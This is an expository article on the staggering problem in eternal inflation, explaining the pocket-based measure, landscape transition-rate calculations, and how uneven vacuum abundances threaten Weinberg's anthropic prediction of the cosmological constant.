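# The staggering problem for probability measures in eternal inflation

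## The measure problem and the prediction that needs a flat prior

The staggering problem arises in calculating probabilities in an eternally inflating universe, where very fast early expansion always continues somewhere. Under one well-studied rule for assigning those probabilities, kinds of universe with almost the same cosmological constant have probabilities that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Steven Weinberg's anthropic prediction of the cosmological constant, the best-known prediction in the field, depends on the assumption that such universes are about equally probable. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin found this conflict in a simplified model of string theory in *Probabilities in the Bousso-Polchinski multiverse* (2006).

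### Eternal inflation and the landscape

The cosmological constant, written Λ, is the energy density of empty space. Matter thins out as space expands but this energy does not, so if a universe keeps expanding, a positive Λ eventually dominates and makes the expansion accelerate. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of our universe is accelerating. In reduced Planck units, which physicists build from the constants of gravity and quantum theory, the observed value of Λ is about 10⁻¹²⁰. Adding up the energies of quantum fluctuations down to the Planck length, where known physics stops applying, gives a value of order 1. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares the mismatch to a dart that misses the centre of the board by 10⁻¹²⁰ centimetres.

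One response is to let Λ differ from place to place. A vacuum is a stable or long-lived state of the fields, with its own Λ and low-energy physics, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces. String theory appears to allow many vacua; a common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰. Physicists call the set of them the landscape.

A long-lived vacuum can decay by quantum tunnelling, much as a uranium nucleus decays radioactively when a helium nucleus escapes without the energy to climb over the barrier that holds it in. In this process, called bubble nucleation, a small bubble of a different vacuum appears at one spot, and its wall moves outward at close to the speed of light. A bubble looks like a complete, infinite universe to its inhabitants, so many authors call it a pocket universe.

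A vacuum with positive Λ expands exponentially, and if it decays more slowly than it expands, the space between bubbles grows faster than the bubbles can fill it. Inflation then ends in one place after another but never everywhere, which is why it is called "eternal". Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, points out that tunnelling rates are exponentially small, so a large landscape would almost certainly contain at least one vacuum with positive Λ that decays slowly enough. Bubbles with positive Λ nucleate further bubbles inside them. Given unlimited time, every vacuum that a chain of transitions can reach forms infinitely often.

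No experiment has confirmed any of this. Janssen thinks the evidence favours a multiverse, but also stresses that the multiverse is not a rigorous consequence of string theory.

### Why infinite counts need a cutoff

In a finite universe, however large, the relative probability of observing A rather than B would be the number of observations of A divided by the number of observations of B. In eternal inflation both numbers are infinite, so the ratio is undefined until someone specifies an order in which to count the observations.

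Vilenkin, in *A measure of the multiverse* (2006), compares the difficulty to asking what fraction of the whole numbers are odd. In the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4, ...), the fraction approaches one half as the list gets longer. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., with two odd numbers for each even one, it approaches two thirds, although both lists contain the same numbers. One can argue that the usual order is the natural one for integers, but bubbles have no such order.

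One could instead count everything that happens before some time t, form the ratio, and let t go to infinity, but general relativity has no universal clock. One candidate is proper time, the time shown by a clock carried along with the expanding space. Another is scale-factor time, the logarithm of the factor by which the space around the clock has expanded. Where expansion is fast, a short stretch of proper time corresponds to a long stretch of scale-factor time, so a cutoff at time t includes different bubbles depending on which clock is used. In the 1990s Andrei Linde and his collaborators found that the volume fractions of different vacua depend strongly on the choice of clock.

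The disagreement does not fade at late times, because the volume grows exponentially. At any moment, a substantial part of all the volume that has ever formed is new and therefore lies close to the cutoff surface. In a slowly growing universe, the region near the cutoff would be a negligible fraction of the total, and its exact shape would not matter.

The choice of measure can have absurd consequences. With a cutoff in proper time, the fastest-inflating regions produce so many new bubbles each moment that young universes vastly outnumber old ones. According to Freivogel, observers living 13 billion years after their local big bang would outnumber those living at 13.7 billion years, as humans do, by a factor of exp(10⁶⁰). Most cosmologists think this refutes the proper-time cutoff.

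A measure is a rule that turns the infinite counts into finite relative probabilities, and the measure problem is the lack of an agreed one. According to Freivogel, either the ratios are meaningless or a full theory of quantum gravity will give them meaning. Most work has assumed the second. The proposals include the pocket-based measure of 2005, which counts bubbles of each kind instead of comparing volumes at a given time, and several rules that count only what lies within reach of a single worldline.

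### The anthropic prediction of Λ

Weinberg's argument dates from 1987, before anyone had measured a nonzero Λ. Galaxies grow from slight excesses of density, which pull in surrounding matter over billions of years. Once the energy of the vacuum exceeds that of matter, the expansion accelerates and this growth effectively stops. If that happens before the first galaxies form, none ever will. Astronomers then knew of galaxies from an epoch when matter was roughly 170 times denser than now, and Weinberg used this to calculate that galaxies could still form with a Λ of up to about 500 times the present matter density. Negative values of Λ are also limited, because they make the universe recollapse, and life needs time to develop before that happens.

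These limits are bounds, and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions* (2004), separates them from predictions. No observer could ever measure a value outside the bounds, so a bound of this kind cannot fail. A prediction has to state which values typical observers will find, on the assumption that humans are typical among them, and a measured value far out in the tail then counts against the theory. The calculation starts from a product:

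P_obs(Λ) ∝ P(Λ) × n_obs(Λ)

Here P_obs(Λ) is the probability that a randomly chosen observer measures the value Λ. P(Λ) is the prior distribution, which describes how common each value is, by volume or by number of bubbles, before accounting for observers. n_obs(Λ) is the number of observers per unit volume in regions with that value.

Nobody knows how to calculate n_obs from first principles. The argument still works because small changes in Λ don't affect chemistry, stars or planets. Λ affects how much matter gets into galaxies but has very little effect on what happens there afterwards. If each unit of galactic matter yields the same number of observers on average, that unknown number cancels, and n_obs is proportional to the fraction of matter in large galaxies, meaning those about as massive as the Milky Way or larger. Not everyone accepts this approach. *Falsifiable anthropic model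 from the string landscape* (2026) avoids counting observers, arguing that it is unclear whether to weight by cosmologists, by living humans or by everyone in history, and considers only whether a universe permits intelligent life at all.

The fraction of matter in large galaxies follows from the Press-Schechter approximation, a standard estimate of how much matter has collapsed into objects above a given mass. In the form that Olum and Schwartz-Perlov (2007), in *Anthropic prediction in a large toy landscape*, use, the result for positive Λ is

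n_obs(Λ) ~ erfc[(Λ/Λ_c)^(1/3)]

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0, and Λ_c is about ten times the observed Λ. At the observed value the formula gives about half as many observers per unit volume as at Λ = 0. At ten times the observed value it gives 16%, and at a hundred times about 0.2%. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin accordingly take the anthropic range, the band around zero in which galaxies form in appreciable numbers, to be about 100 times the observed Λ, or 10⁻¹¹⁸ in Planck units.

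If P(Λ) is constant across this band (the flat prior assumption), P_obs is proportional to n_obs. Galaxies are most plentiful near Λ = 0, but the interval around zero is so narrow that very few vacua fall within it. Typical observers should therefore find a Λ large enough to have begun interfering with galaxy formation. Weinberg wrote in 1989 that he would expect Λ to be 10 to 100 times the present matter density, when most particle physicists assumed it was exactly zero. The measured value turned out to be a little over twice the matter density. In Vilenkin's calculation, the median of the distribution is about 20 times the observed value, and the observed value lies within the 95% range.

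The prediction is therefore loose, and the observed Λ is on the low side of the predicted range. It is still a remarkable result compared with an estimate that misses by 120 orders of magnitude.

Critics have objected that other constants should vary as well. If the initial density fluctuations were larger, galaxies would form earlier and could form even with a larger Λ, so the constraint on Λ alone would weaken. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* (2005), answered that the prediction still holds when applied to Λ divided by the matter density and by the cube of the fluctuation size on galactic scales. The observed value of that ratio also falls well inside the 95% range. They again assume a flat prior in Λ.

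### The case for flatness, and how much rests on it

The argument for a flat prior comes from papers by Vilenkin and Weinberg in the mid-1990s. Across the landscape, Λ should range over values set by the Planck scale, roughly from −1 to 1 in Planck units, while the anthropic range is only 10⁻¹¹⁸ wide. A smooth prior that changes appreciably only over distances of order 1 therefore changes by about one part in 10¹¹⁸ across the anthropic range, so it is effectively constant there. If supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between types of particle, lowers the scale over which Λ varies, the anthropic range is still tens of orders of magnitude smaller than the full range.

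This argument is attractive because it does not require knowing P(Λ) or solving the measure problem. Any measure that yields a smooth prior yields the same prediction. The argument does require that the prior be smooth and that nothing in the fundamental theory single out Λ = 0.

The prediction depends strongly on the flat prior, and one extra power of Λ is enough to make it fail. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin cite a calculation by Levon Pogosian for a prior proportional to Λ. The 2-sigma range, which should contain about 95% of observers, becomes 10 to 500 times the observed value, and the data exclude the model at 99.9% confidence. Ignoring n_obs, values up to the observed Λ carry one hundredth of the weight in the interval from zero to 100 times that value if the prior is flat, but only one ten-thousandth if it is proportional to Λ. A prior proportional to Λ is a poor candidate for the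 truth because it vanishes at Λ = 0, which makes zero a special value, but it is still an effective test of the prediction's sensitivity.

In *On likely values of the cosmological constant* (1999), an early challenge to flatness, Garriga and Vilenkin argued that the prior need not be flat in models where Λ is the energy V(φ) of a very slowly changing field φ. If all values of φ are equally likely, the prior for Λ is proportional to 1/|V′(φ)|, because each interval of Λ covers more values of φ where the slope is gentler. V(φ) has to change extremely slowly with φ, so φ can change by a large amount while Λ crosses the anthropic range, and the slope might change over that range.

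Weinberg, in *A Priori Probability Distribution of the Cosmological Constant* (2000), replied that the prior usually does not change enough across the anthropic range to matter. For a broad class of potentials, the fractional change is about the largest vacuum energy that permits galaxies divided by the natural energy scale of the potential, which is a tiny ratio. He conceded that there are exceptions, such as a "washboard" potential with very small slope and ripples. A flat prior therefore seems a reasonable default for a Λ that varies continuously, though it does not hold for every potential.

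Recent astrophysical work gives the prediction less support, even with a flat prior. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, assumed that the number of observers in a universe is proportional to all the stars it ever forms. They found a median Λ of 539 times the observed value and a 0.5% probability of a value as low as ours. Earlier simulations that they cite gave probabilities of 12.9% and 1.9%. Their own model also omits negative Λ and does not explicitly treat the energy that black holes inject into galaxies, so the flat-prior prediction now looks doubtful but not refuted.

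The same calculation also shows how sensitive the result is to the prior. With a prior proportional to Λ^(−0.75), the probability of a value of Λ as low as ours rises from 0.5% to 39%. Sorini and colleagues know of no compelling theoretical reason to adopt that prior, and they warn against choosing a prior because it gives the right answer.

The landscape raises a more basic difficulty, which Vilenkin noted in 2004. The argument for flatness treats P as a smooth function of Λ. In a landscape, Λ is the sum of many contributions, and two vacua can agree in Λ to a hundred decimal places while differing in nearly all of those contributions. Inflation reaches such vacua by different chains of transitions, so Vilenkin expected their probabilities to differ by large exponential factors, which might destroy the prediction. Testing this requires a measure and a model in which the transition rates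 can be calculated, and he and Schwartz-Perlov had both by 2006.

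## How counting bubbles produces a staggered distribution

By 2006, Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin could use the pocket-based measure, which Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov and colleagues had proposed in *Probabilities in the inflationary multiverse* (2005). It selects bubbles by their size instead of when they form, which avoids having to choose a clock.

### The pocket-based measure

The comoving size of an object is its size on a grid that is drawn on space at some early moment and stretches as space expands. The space ahead of a bubble's wall expands exponentially, so the wall only ever covers a finite distance on the grid. The bubble's final comoving radius is 1/(Ha), where H is the expansion rate of the parent vacuum and a is the factor by which space has expanded by the time the bubble forms. Bubbles that form later end up smaller on the grid.

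Of the infinitely many bubbles that form in a patch of space, only a finite number are larger than some small comoving size ε. The measure counts the bubbles of each kind that are larger than ε, takes the ratios of these counts, and lets ε go to zero to get the relative abundance p_j of each vacuum j.

These ratios don't depend on how anyone labels time. A change of coordinates can stretch the grid, but within a small enough patch it stretches every bubble in the same way, and even a tiny patch contains enough bubbles to give the ratios. The initial state of the universe drops out too. As Vilenkin explains, late bubbles dominate the count, and eternal inflation settles into the same late-time behaviour from any starting point. (It does have to start somewhere with positive Λ.)

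Garriga and his colleagues did not derive the measure from a deeper theory, and they wrote that they could not claim it was the only consistent one. *Eternal observers and bubble abundances in the landscape* gives the measure some support, using models where every vacuum has positive Λ. In such models a single worldline passes through an endless sequence of bubbles, and the frequency of each kind in the sequence agrees with the pocket-based count.

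### From transition rates to abundances

To calculate p_j, one first needs the fraction f_j of comoving volume that vacuum j occupies at time t. It obeys a rate equation:

df_j/dt = Σ_i (κ_ji f_i − κ_ij f_j)

Here κ_ij is the probability per unit scale-factor time that an observer in vacuum j will end up in vacuum i. The first term is the volume that vacuum j gains from bubbles of j forming elsewhere, and the second is the volume it loses to bubbles forming inside it.

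Vacua with positive Λ are recyclable, meaning that they can decay to vacua of either lower or higher Λ. Vacua with zero or negative Λ are terminal: they cannot produce bubbles of higher energy, so for this purpose the chain of transitions ends there. Terminal vacua gain comoving volume and never give it back, so the fraction in recyclable vacua shrinks towards zero. (Their physical volume still grows.) After a long time all the recyclable fractions shrink at the same rate, in fixed proportions:

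f_α(t) ≈ s_α e^(−qt)

In the language of linear algebra, the list of proportions s_α is an eigenvector of the matrix of transition rates, and q is the smallest decay rate that the matrix allows. The abundances follow from it:

p_j ∝ Σ_α H_α^q κ_jα s_α

Since q is exponentially small, H_α^q is very close to 1. The abundance of vacuum j is therefore the sum, over all possible parent vacua, of the amount of each parent times the rate at which it produces j.

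In an example from Garriga and colleagues, a vacuum F can decay either to a terminal vacuum A or to an intermediate vacuum I, which decays to a terminal vacuum B. The ratio of A bubbles to B bubbles depends on whether F or I decays more slowly. If I decays more slowly, F becomes negligible compared with I as time passes, while I goes on producing bubbles of B. In the limit, B outnumbers A by an infinite factor, even if F decays to A far more often than to I. If F decays more slowly, the ratio is finite.

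### The Bousso-Polchinski model

The abundances now require a landscape with known transition rates. Bousso and Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*, devised a simple one to explain how a theory without any extremely small parameters could still contain a vacuum with a tiny Λ. Their model has J fluxes, which are fields that fill space uniformly and contribute positive energy. Each flux comes in whole-number multiples n_a of a basic charge q_a, so that

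Λ = Λ_bare + ½ Σ n_a² q_a²

where Λ_bare is large and negative and stands for all other contributions.

With a single flux, the steps in Λ are far too coarse. Even in the most favourable case Bousso and Polchinski considered, they are about 10⁻⁷⁵ in Planck units, some 45 orders of magnitude larger than the observed Λ. Combining many fluxes makes the spacing much finer. With J fluxes, each vacuum is a point on a J-dimensional grid, and Λ depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so the vacua with Λ close to zero lie in a thin spherical shell. Bousso and Polchinski estimated that with 100 fluxes and charges of around 1/40, some grid points would fall within a shell as thin as the observed Λ requires, provided that few vacua share exactly the same Λ.

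Two points in this shell can have almost identical values of Λ and still be on opposite sides of the sphere. This matters because transitions move through the grid one step at a time. A bubble's wall is a charged membrane, and one of the n_a changes by 1 across it. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin neglected larger steps, which are probably much rarer.

The rate of a downward step, which lowers Λ, is roughly e^(−B), where B depends on the charge, on n_a and on the starting value of Λ. The reverse step has the rate

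κ_up = κ_down × exp[−24π²(1/Λ_low − 1/Λ_high)]

up to factors that hardly matter next to the exponential. The quantity 24π²/Λ is the entropy of a vacuum with positive Λ, so an upward jump is a fluctuation from a high-entropy state to a low-entropy one. Since 24π² is about 237, a jump from Λ = 0.5 to Λ = 1 is 10¹⁰³ times slower than the reverse. Starting from a lower value is much worse: a jump from 0.1 to 0.6 is about 10⁸⁵⁷ times slower than the reverse. The suppression becomes infinite as Λ_low approaches zero, which is why a vacuum with Λ = 0 is terminal.

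### Up from the dominant vacuum, then down

Because upward jumps are so rare, the total decay rate of a vacuum is almost exactly the sum of its downward rates, D_j. The dominant vacuum is the recyclable vacuum with the smallest D_j, and almost all of the recyclable comoving volume ends up in it. Bousso and Yang (*Landscape Predictions from Cosmological Vacuum Selection*, 2007) describe the measure as effectively populating the landscape from its longest-lived vacuum.

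Decays are slower at low energy, so the dominant vacuum should have a fairly small Λ, though not necessarily the smallest. Schwartz-Perlov (2008), in *Anthropic prediction for a large multi-jump landscape*, points out that once Λ is well below the size of a jump, the decay rate hardly depends on Λ, and the sizes of the available jumps determine which vacuum lasts longest. We therefore have no reason to expect the dominant vacuum to be in the anthropic range.

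The dominant vacuum can only decay downward to terminal vacua. If it could jump down to a vacuum α with positive Λ, each downward jump from α would start from a lower energy than the same jump from the dominant vacuum, and would be slower. The total decay rate D_α would then be smaller than the dominant vacuum's, which contradicts the definition of the dominant vacuum. Every other recyclable vacuum therefore forms through a chain that starts with an upward jump.

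The appendix of the 2006 paper works through a small case with two fluxes, each taking the values 0, 1 or 2. The nine vacua form a square grid, numbered like the keys of a telephone:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Vacuum 1 has no flux and vacuum 9 has the most. Vacua 1, 2 and 4 are terminal, and Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin assume that vacuum 5 is dominant. Vacuum 5 can decay downward only to 2 or 4. It can produce vacuum 3 only by first jumping up to 6, which can then decay to 3, and it has to go through 8 to produce vacuum 7. Vacuum 9 is much rarer still because it requires two upward jumps.

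Olum and Schwartz-Perlov later derived a formula that covers chains of any length. If * denotes the dominant vacuum,

p_α = Σ (κ_αa κ_ab ⋯ κ_z*) / [(D_a − D_*)(D_b − D_*) ⋯ (D_z − D_*)]

where the sum runs over all chains of intermediate vacua a, b, ..., z that connect * to α. For each chain, one multiplies the rates of all the jumps and divides by the decay rate of every intermediate vacuum, less the tiny rate D_*. For a downward jump, the ratio κ_ab/D_b is simply the fraction of decays of b that lead to a. In the nine-vacuum grid, the shortest chain to vacuum 3 gives

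p₃ ≈ κ₃₆ κ₆₅ / (D₆ − D₅)

which is the rate of jumping from 5 up to 6, multiplied by the fraction of 6 that then decays to 3. Replacing 6 by 8 and 3 by 7 gives the abundance of vacuum 7.

When a chain has several upward jumps, their suppression factors multiply and the intermediate values of Λ cancel. What remains is

exp[−24π²(1/Λ_* − 1/Λ_max)]

where Λ_max is the highest value that the chain reaches. The most productive chains make all their upward jumps first, because an upward jump is easier from a higher starting point.

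The part of this factor that contains Λ_* is extremely small, but every chain that leaves the dominant vacuum upward shares it. *Eternal Inflation in Swampy Landscapes* (2019) also notes that this shared suppression does not affect the relative abundances of the vacua that matter. The part that differs between chains is exp(24π²/Λ_max). Suppose two vacua have the same Λ, but the chain leading to one peaks at 0.6 and the chain leading to the other peaks at 0.7. All else equal, the vacuum whose chain peaks at 0.6 is more common by a factor of exp[24π²(1/0.6 − 1/0.7)], which is about e⁵⁶, or 10²⁴.

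### The two calculations of 2006

*Density Perturbations and the Cosmological Constant from Inflationary Landscapes* (2005) had already noted that the dominant vacuum generally decays at different rates to different regions of a landscape, so the prior might not be smooth even after averaging unless there were many suitable vacua. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin later quantified the effect.

Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin used a Bousso-Polchinski model with seven fluxes, charges between 0.39 and 0.53, and Λ_bare = −0.702. Each n_a ranged from −4 to 4, which gives about 10⁷ vacua. The matrix of transition rates is too large, and its entries differ too much in size, for standard software to handle, so they used perturbation theory, treating the upward rates as small corrections. At zeroth order, with no upward jumps, the only vacua with nonzero abundance are the terminal ones that the dominant vacuum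 decays to directly. The first-order calculation adds every vacuum that a chain with exactly one upward jump can reach.

The dominant vacuum was (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with one unit of every flux. Many other recyclable vacua have a lower Λ, but those with two units of any flux decay faster. Without gravity, the exponent B for a step from 2 to 1 is 27 times smaller than for a step from 1 to 0 in the same flux, and it is still smaller when gravity is included.

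The dominant vacuum has seven possible upward jumps, one for each flux. Downward jumps from the resulting vacua lead to others, such as (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and further jumps continue the chain. On a plot of abundance against Λ, the vacua form groups according to how many jumps they are from the dominant vacuum. The abundances span more than 300 orders of magnitude, and many vacua with close values of Λ have very different abundances.

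One can check this for a particular pair of vacua using the published charges. The dominant vacuum has Λ ≈ 0.075. Raising the sixth flux to 2 and then lowering the second to 0 leads to a vacuum with Λ ≈ 0.2434, by way of a peak at 0.320. Raising the seventh flux and lowering the first leads to Λ ≈ 0.2439, by way of a peak at 0.385. The two values of Λ differ by about 0.2%, but the difference in the peaks favours the first vacuum by a factor of about 10⁵⁴. The difference in the rates of the downward jumps reduces this advantage by less than a factor of a thousand.

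A second set of charges that varied more made the groups less distinct, but the distribution looked just as irregular. The pattern might still have been specific to the Bousso-Polchinski model, so Schwartz-Perlov repeated the calculation for a different landscape in *Probabilities in the Arkani-Hamed-Dimopolous-Kachru landscape* (2006).

Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Kachru, in *Predictive Landscapes and New Physics at a TeV* (2005), had built that landscape from ordinary fields instead of fluxes. Each field has two possible resting values, one with higher energy than the other, and the fields do not affect one another. With N fields there are 2^N vacua, and

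Λ = Λ_average + Σ η_a V_a

where η_a is +1 if field a is in its higher state and −1 if it is in its lower state, and V_a is half the energy difference between the two. A transition switches one field. Because Λ is a sum of many independent terms, the number of vacua at each value of Λ follows a bell curve, and a large enough landscape has a dense set of vacua near Λ = 0 if the peak of the curve is close to zero.

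Schwartz-Perlov used ten fields, which gives 1,024 vacua, and set the average to zero. The dominant vacuum had Λ = 0.0019 and allowed only five upward jumps, because the other five fields were already in their higher states. The distribution was staggered again. Because the dominant vacuum's Λ is so low, the upward jumps are suppressed by a factor of roughly 10⁵⁴⁰⁰⁰. The abundances are therefore far smaller than in the flux model, but all the vacua beyond the first jump share most of that factor. Vacua that descend from the same upward jump differ in abundance by a few orders of magnitude, but the plot's vertical scale is so large that they look almost equal.

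Both models therefore behave as Vilenkin expected in 2004. He and Schwartz-Perlov expect the same behavior in any landscape that produces closely spaced values of Λ from a wide spread of underlying states.

### What the calculations leave out

The number of bubbles is not quite the prior distribution. A habitable bubble needs a period of slow-roll inflation after it forms, during which a field moves gradually down its potential while space continues to expand rapidly. If this stretches lengths by a factor Z_j, the prior is

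P_j ∝ p_j Z_j³

The factor Z_j³ could even out the abundances only if it were large where p_j is small, and Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin see no reason for such a correlation. The chain of transitions that leads to a bubble determines p_j, whereas Z_j depends on what happens inside the bubble afterwards. They did not calculate Z_j, so this is a plausibility argument, but a factor unrelated to p_j would be more likely to add to the scatter than to remove it. They make a similar argument about other constants of nature. Restricting the comparison to vacua with the same particle physics as ours should not even out the abundances unless particle physics is correlated with bubble abundance.

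A more serious limitation is that both calculations stop at first order. In the seven-flux model, one upward jump gives access to positive-Λ vacua from at most 399 combinations of fluxes, ignoring signs, in a landscape of about 10⁷ vacua. Almost certainly none of these vacua is in the anthropic range. Even if all 10⁷ vacua were spread evenly over an interval of Λ of length 1, the expected number in a band 10⁻¹¹⁸ wide would be 10⁻¹¹¹. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin therefore found staggering among vacua that nobody could observe, and applying their result to habitable vacua is an extrapolation.

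Vacua that need two or more upward jumps are each much rarer, but there are many more of them. Schwartz-Perlov found it technically prohibitive to extend the calculation to the high orders needed to cover enough of the landscape. She called the calculated distributions "the tip of the iceberg" and thought it entirely possible that the vacua in the anthropic range are smoothly distributed after all.

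## When a very large landscape averages the unevenness away

If the vacua in the anthropic range are as staggered as the ones in the 2006 calculation, typical observers should see a universe very unlike ours. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin give the example of a vacuum with Λ ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁴, about a million times the observed value, that is 10²⁰⁰ times more abundant than any vacuum with a smaller positive Λ. Space there accelerates so early that only about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the matter ends up in galaxies, but the vacuum is so abundant that it still has about 10⁹⁰ times more observers than any of the others. Most observers would live in a lone galaxy, with nearly empty space all the way to the horizon.

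The numbers are only illustrative. The erfc formula for n_obs falls faster, reaching 10⁻¹¹⁰ at about 40,000 times the observed Λ, but the argument works just as well there.

A vacuum like this is likely to exist because a wider interval contains more vacua. The interval from zero to 10⁻¹¹⁴ is 10,000 times wider than the anthropic range, so its most abundant vacuum probably lies outside that range. That vacuum could lie close to zero by chance, but Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin concede that the anthropic explanation loses much of its appeal if it depends on such a coincidence.

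### How many vacua are enough

Averaging could prevent this outcome if the anthropic range contains enough vacua. If abundances span K orders of magnitude, we can sort the vacua into 10K bins, each holding vacua of similar abundance. If the anthropic range holds far fewer than 10K vacua, most of them fall into different bins, and one or a few dominate. If it holds far more, even a small part of the range can include vacua from every bin, and the average abundance could be the same in each part. Joseph Polchinski told Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin that Paul Steinhardt had suggested a similar argument to him.

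In the seven-flux model K was about 300, which gives 3,000 bins. This figure is rough, because making abundances within a bin agree to 10% takes about 24 bins per order of magnitude, or about 7,000 in all. The difference hardly matters for a landscape of 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua. If their values of Λ spread over a range of about 1, about 10³⁸² of them lie in the anthropic range. Only those with nearly the same particle physics as ours count, but plenty could remain even if this requirement excludes the vast majority.

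The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the argument assumes that each bin gets roughly the same number of vacua. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin doubt that the most abundant vacua are spread this evenly. Rare vacua contribute significantly only if their number grows about as fast as their abundance falls. If they are 10¹⁰⁰ times more numerous than common ones but each is 10²⁰⁰ times less abundant, they contribute almost nothing.

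### A landscape with one jump size

Olum and Schwartz-Perlov examined this trade-off in a model simple enough to solve analytically. Their model is a version of the landscape of Arkani-Hamed and colleagues with 2J = 1600 fields and therefore 2¹⁶⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁸²) vacua. Switching any field between its lower and higher states changes Λ by the same amount, the jump size c. In the vacua of interest, which include the dominant vacuum, half of the fields are in each state and Λ lies between 0 and c.

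To get from the dominant vacuum to another vacuum of this kind, n fields have to jump up and n others down. Olum and Schwartz-Perlov call n the vacuum's level. Level n contains (J choose n)² vacua, which is 640,000 at level 1 and about 7 × 10¹¹⁹ at level 34. With c = 1, the lowest positive Λ at level 33 is typically about 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁸, which is too large for the anthropic range. At level 34 it is about 10⁻¹²⁰, and about 70 vacua fall in the range. With c = 0.001, level 33 is the first to have vacua in the range.

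Higher levels have more vacua, but each is less abundant. Near n = 34, the next level has about 500 times as many vacua. Reaching each one takes two more jumps, and each extra jump competes with more than 800 alternatives. The jumps can also occur in more orders, which partly offsets this, so each vacuum is about 570 times less abundant. The larger number of vacua nearly makes up for this loss, and the total abundance of the next level is about 0.84 times that of the current one.

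What remains is the effect of the peak. A chain to level n climbs to Λ_max = nc, and the factor exp(24π²/Λ_max) in the abundance favours chains with low peaks. Going up one level multiplies it by approximately

exp[−24π²/(cn²)]

This is about 0.8 for c = 1 and about 10⁻⁹⁴ for c = 0.001.

With c = 1, level 35 therefore has about 70% of the total weight of level 34, and level 36 has about 70% of the weight of level 35. Level 35 has about 34,000 vacua in the anthropic range and level 36 has about 15 million, so no single vacuum dominates. The prior is still far from smooth, since each level adds a much denser set of much rarer vacua, and Olum and Schwartz-Perlov call it fractal. But on average it is flat enough to recover the usual anthropic prediction, contrary to Bousso and Yang's claim earlier in 2007 that the pocket-based measure could not solve the cosmological constant problem.

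With c = 0.001, evaluating the formulas of Olum and Schwartz-Perlov gives a very different result. Most observers live at level 32, where the lowest Λ is typically about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁸, or 450 times the observed value. The density of observers there is only a few millionths of its value at Λ = 0. Level 33 includes vacua with Λ as small as ours, but its total weight is roughly 90 orders of magnitude lower.

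Olum and Schwartz-Perlov also derive an upper limit on n_obs for typical observers, on a scale where n_obs is 1 at Λ = 0. The limit is 0.05 for c = 0.001 and 10⁻¹³ for c = 0.0001. In their simplified formula, the observed Λ corresponds to an n_obs of about 0.85. They write that for c = 0.0001 the model predicts "a universe utterly unlike our own".

The prediction works in this model for c above about 0.2 and fails for c below about 0.003. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin did not analyse the values in between, which may be the relevant ones. They mention a Bousso-Polchinski landscape with 100 fluxes and charges of about 0.1 as dense enough to contain the observed Λ. Removing the last unit of a flux in that landscape changes Λ by half the square of the charge, or about 0.005. The thresholds would be somewhat different in a flux model, but this landscape is not clearly in the range where the prediction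 works.

Real landscapes should have jumps of many sizes. Olum and Schwartz-Perlov conjectured that landscapes with large jumps tend to give the standard prediction and that those with small jumps do not. Adding some large jumps to a landscape of small ones might not be enough to give the standard prediction. If small jumps alone can produce vacua near the anthropic range, chains of small jumps have the lowest peaks, so the vacua they lead to could still dominate.

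### A landscape with 1,600 jump sizes

Schwartz-Perlov tested the conjecture in 2008 with a model of 1,600 fields, whose jumps have sizes c, 2c, 3c, up to 1,600c. Here c is the smallest jump, so the same value of c gives much larger jumps than in the 2007 model.

At low Λ, larger downward jumps are faster, so in the dominant vacuum the 468 fields with the largest jumps are already in their lower states and the other 1,132 are in their higher states. Every upward jump from this vacuum is therefore at least 1,133c, so small jumps do not provide the low routes that Olum and Schwartz-Perlov worried about. A typical chain to the anthropic range has about 20 upward jumps, averaging 1,366c, and about 48 downward jumps, averaging 566c.

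Vacua that need the same numbers of jumps no longer have exactly the same abundance, because the jumps differ in size. Schwartz-Perlov could not calculate the abundance of each one, so she compared three kinds of route. An "evenly spread" route uses jumps whose sizes are regularly spaced across those available. An "extreme" route uses only the largest and smallest available jumps, and a "clumped" route uses only jumps close to the average size. The table gives −ln P for each route, where P is its relative probability. Larger values mean rarer routes, and a difference of 1 is a factor of e in probability.

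| Kind of route | c = 0.01, 19 jumps up | c = 0.01, 20 jumps up | c = 0.001, 19 jumps up | c = 0.001, 20 jumps up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 454.6 | 475.7 | 545.0 | 566.6 |
| Extreme | 453.7 | 474.7 | 528.9 | 549.9 |
| Clumped | 452.6 | 473.7 | 564.2 | 585.3 |

With 19 upward jumps, the three routes differ by about 2 in natural logarithm at c = 0.01, a factor of 8. At c = 0.001 they differ by about 35, a factor of about 10¹⁵.

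This difference comes from the competition between jumps along the way, not from the peaks, because all three routes climb to about the same Λ. At c = 0.01, the last downward jump of an evenly spread route has a probability of about 1 in 1,700, close to the 1 in 1,100 or so that an even choice among the available jumps would give. At c = 0.001, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁶. Tunnelling exponents are proportional to 1/c, so reducing c by a factor of ten turns modest differences between rates into enormous ones.

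For c = 0.01, Schwartz-Perlov treats vacua with the same numbers of jumps as equally abundant and finds an effectively flat prior. A group with one more downward jump contains about 20 times as many vacua, but each is about 20 times less abundant, so many groups have similar total weight. The 2007 model has a similar trade-off.

For c = 0.001 she concludes only that the distribution may not be smooth. This caution seems right, because three hand-picked kinds of route show that abundances vary widely, but not how many vacua have each abundance. A spread of 15 orders of magnitude could average out over a few hundred vacua if they were evenly distributed among the bins.

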